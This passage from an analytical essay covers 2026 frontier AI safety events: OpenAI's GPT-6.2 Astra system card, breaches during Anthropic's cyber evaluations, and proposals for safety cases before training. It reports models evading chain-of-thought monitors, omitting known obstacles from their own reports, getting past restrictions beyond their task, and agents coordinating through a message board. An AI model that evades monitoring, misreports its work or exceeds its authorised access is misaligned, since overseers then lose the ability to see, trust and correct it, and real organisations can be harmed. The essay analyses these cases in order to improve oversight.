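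Like the abilities in RepliBench, this one is hard for OpenAI to withhold from customers, because it is a large part of what they pay for. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises the model for hard projects, cleaner code and scientific work. A company would lose many more customers by refusing to debug training code or analyse an experiment than it loses by refusing to write attack software.

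The new model's prices per token are also 20% below GPT-6 Astra's, and on one test of professional work it scored 5.2 points higher at less than a third of the cost. Capability thresholds don't usually account for price, but price determines how many attempts a user can afford. If a model has a 5% chance of completing a difficult piece of research, ten attempts give it a 40% chance of at least one success. At a third of the cost, the same money pays for 30 attempts, which raises the chance to 79%.

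OpenAI says it applied its strongest safeguards yet, but some results in the system card cast doubt on them. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring, the measure on which OpenAI based its new rules in August. It was also more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. The two models scored about the same on most other alignment tests.

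Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with admitting that the model had crossed the threshold, but he doesn't expect the added safeguards to be enough in the situations that matter most. He sees the unchanged scores as a setback because he expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve. Monitors that see both a model's reasoning and its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, but he thinks that reading the reasoning has lost its value where it matters most, or soon will. OpenAI would have to respond that it doesn't rely on any single safeguard. Isolated networks and encrypted models work whether or not anyone can follow the model's reasoning.

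### Anthropic's breaches and pauses

Anthropic's tests, like OpenAI's, reached real targets. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, one of them internal, had breached three outside organisations during evaluations it had set up wrongly (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The earliest incident happened in April, and Anthropic disclosed a fourth in September.

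The incidents had different causes, so they are evidence of different things. OpenAI's agents got past restrictions that were in place, and many wrote that what they were doing was out of scope. A mistake in setting up a test can also give a model access that its testers never meant it to have. If the model then attacks a real company, believing it is part of the exercise, the company suffers the same damage, but the attack is evidence of the model's capability and not necessarily of any inclination to exceed its task.

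Anthropic's response resembled OpenAI's. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Halting the evaluations removes the immediate danger, but it also stops the company from getting new capability measurements just when it has found that its models can do more than it had planned for.

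Anthropic has nevertheless rated its own risk as "low". That rating is hard to compare with the incidents because it could mean that breaches are rare, that they do limited harm, or that safeguards would stop the serious ones. Each claim needs its own evidence. Outsiders could more easily check a rate of breaches per thousand test runs, with and without the usual safeguards.

### Safety cases before training

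All these decisions came after something had gone wrong or a model was nearly finished. OpenAI has proposed that developers make a safety case before a training run begins. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. Engineers already write them for systems such as nuclear plants and aircraft. The proposal would put the burden of proof on the developer, who would have to show why a run may start instead of waiting for someone else to show why it should stop.

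OpenAI's August pause suggests what evidence it might use. Before restarting its largest run, OpenAI planned to do smaller training runs and evaluations, test its safeguards, and gather further evidence of alignment. For a model like the one behind the July attack, a case would have to cover at least what the agents could reach from the training environment, how often earlier models had probed the environment's limits, and how quickly staff could notice trouble and stop.

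Small runs are weak evidence about large ones, though, as the July incident shows. A single agent was enough to start the message board. Suppose each agent has a one in 10,000 chance of doing so. A trial with 100 agents would then produce a board about 1% of the time, and a run with 20,000 agents 86% of the time. Once a board exists, agents no longer act independently, so a rate measured on isolated agents doesn't carry over. Running the trial at full size would solve this, but the trial would then be as risky as the run itself.

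A good case would also require knowing why earlier models misbehaved. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to ask whether misbehaviour originated in particular training runs and whether the planned remedies would address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to leave these questions out of the investigation of the July attack. OpenAI restarted its largest run two days after the findings came out.

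Mowshowitz's objections to monitoring also apply here. A safety case that depends on reading a model's reasoning gets weaker as models learn to evade monitoring, and one that depends on behavioural tests gets weaker as they learn to recognise the tests. A developer could rely more on isolation, which doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. But the developer would still need a measure of the model's capability to know whether the isolation would hold, and that measure would have to be ready before the model exists.
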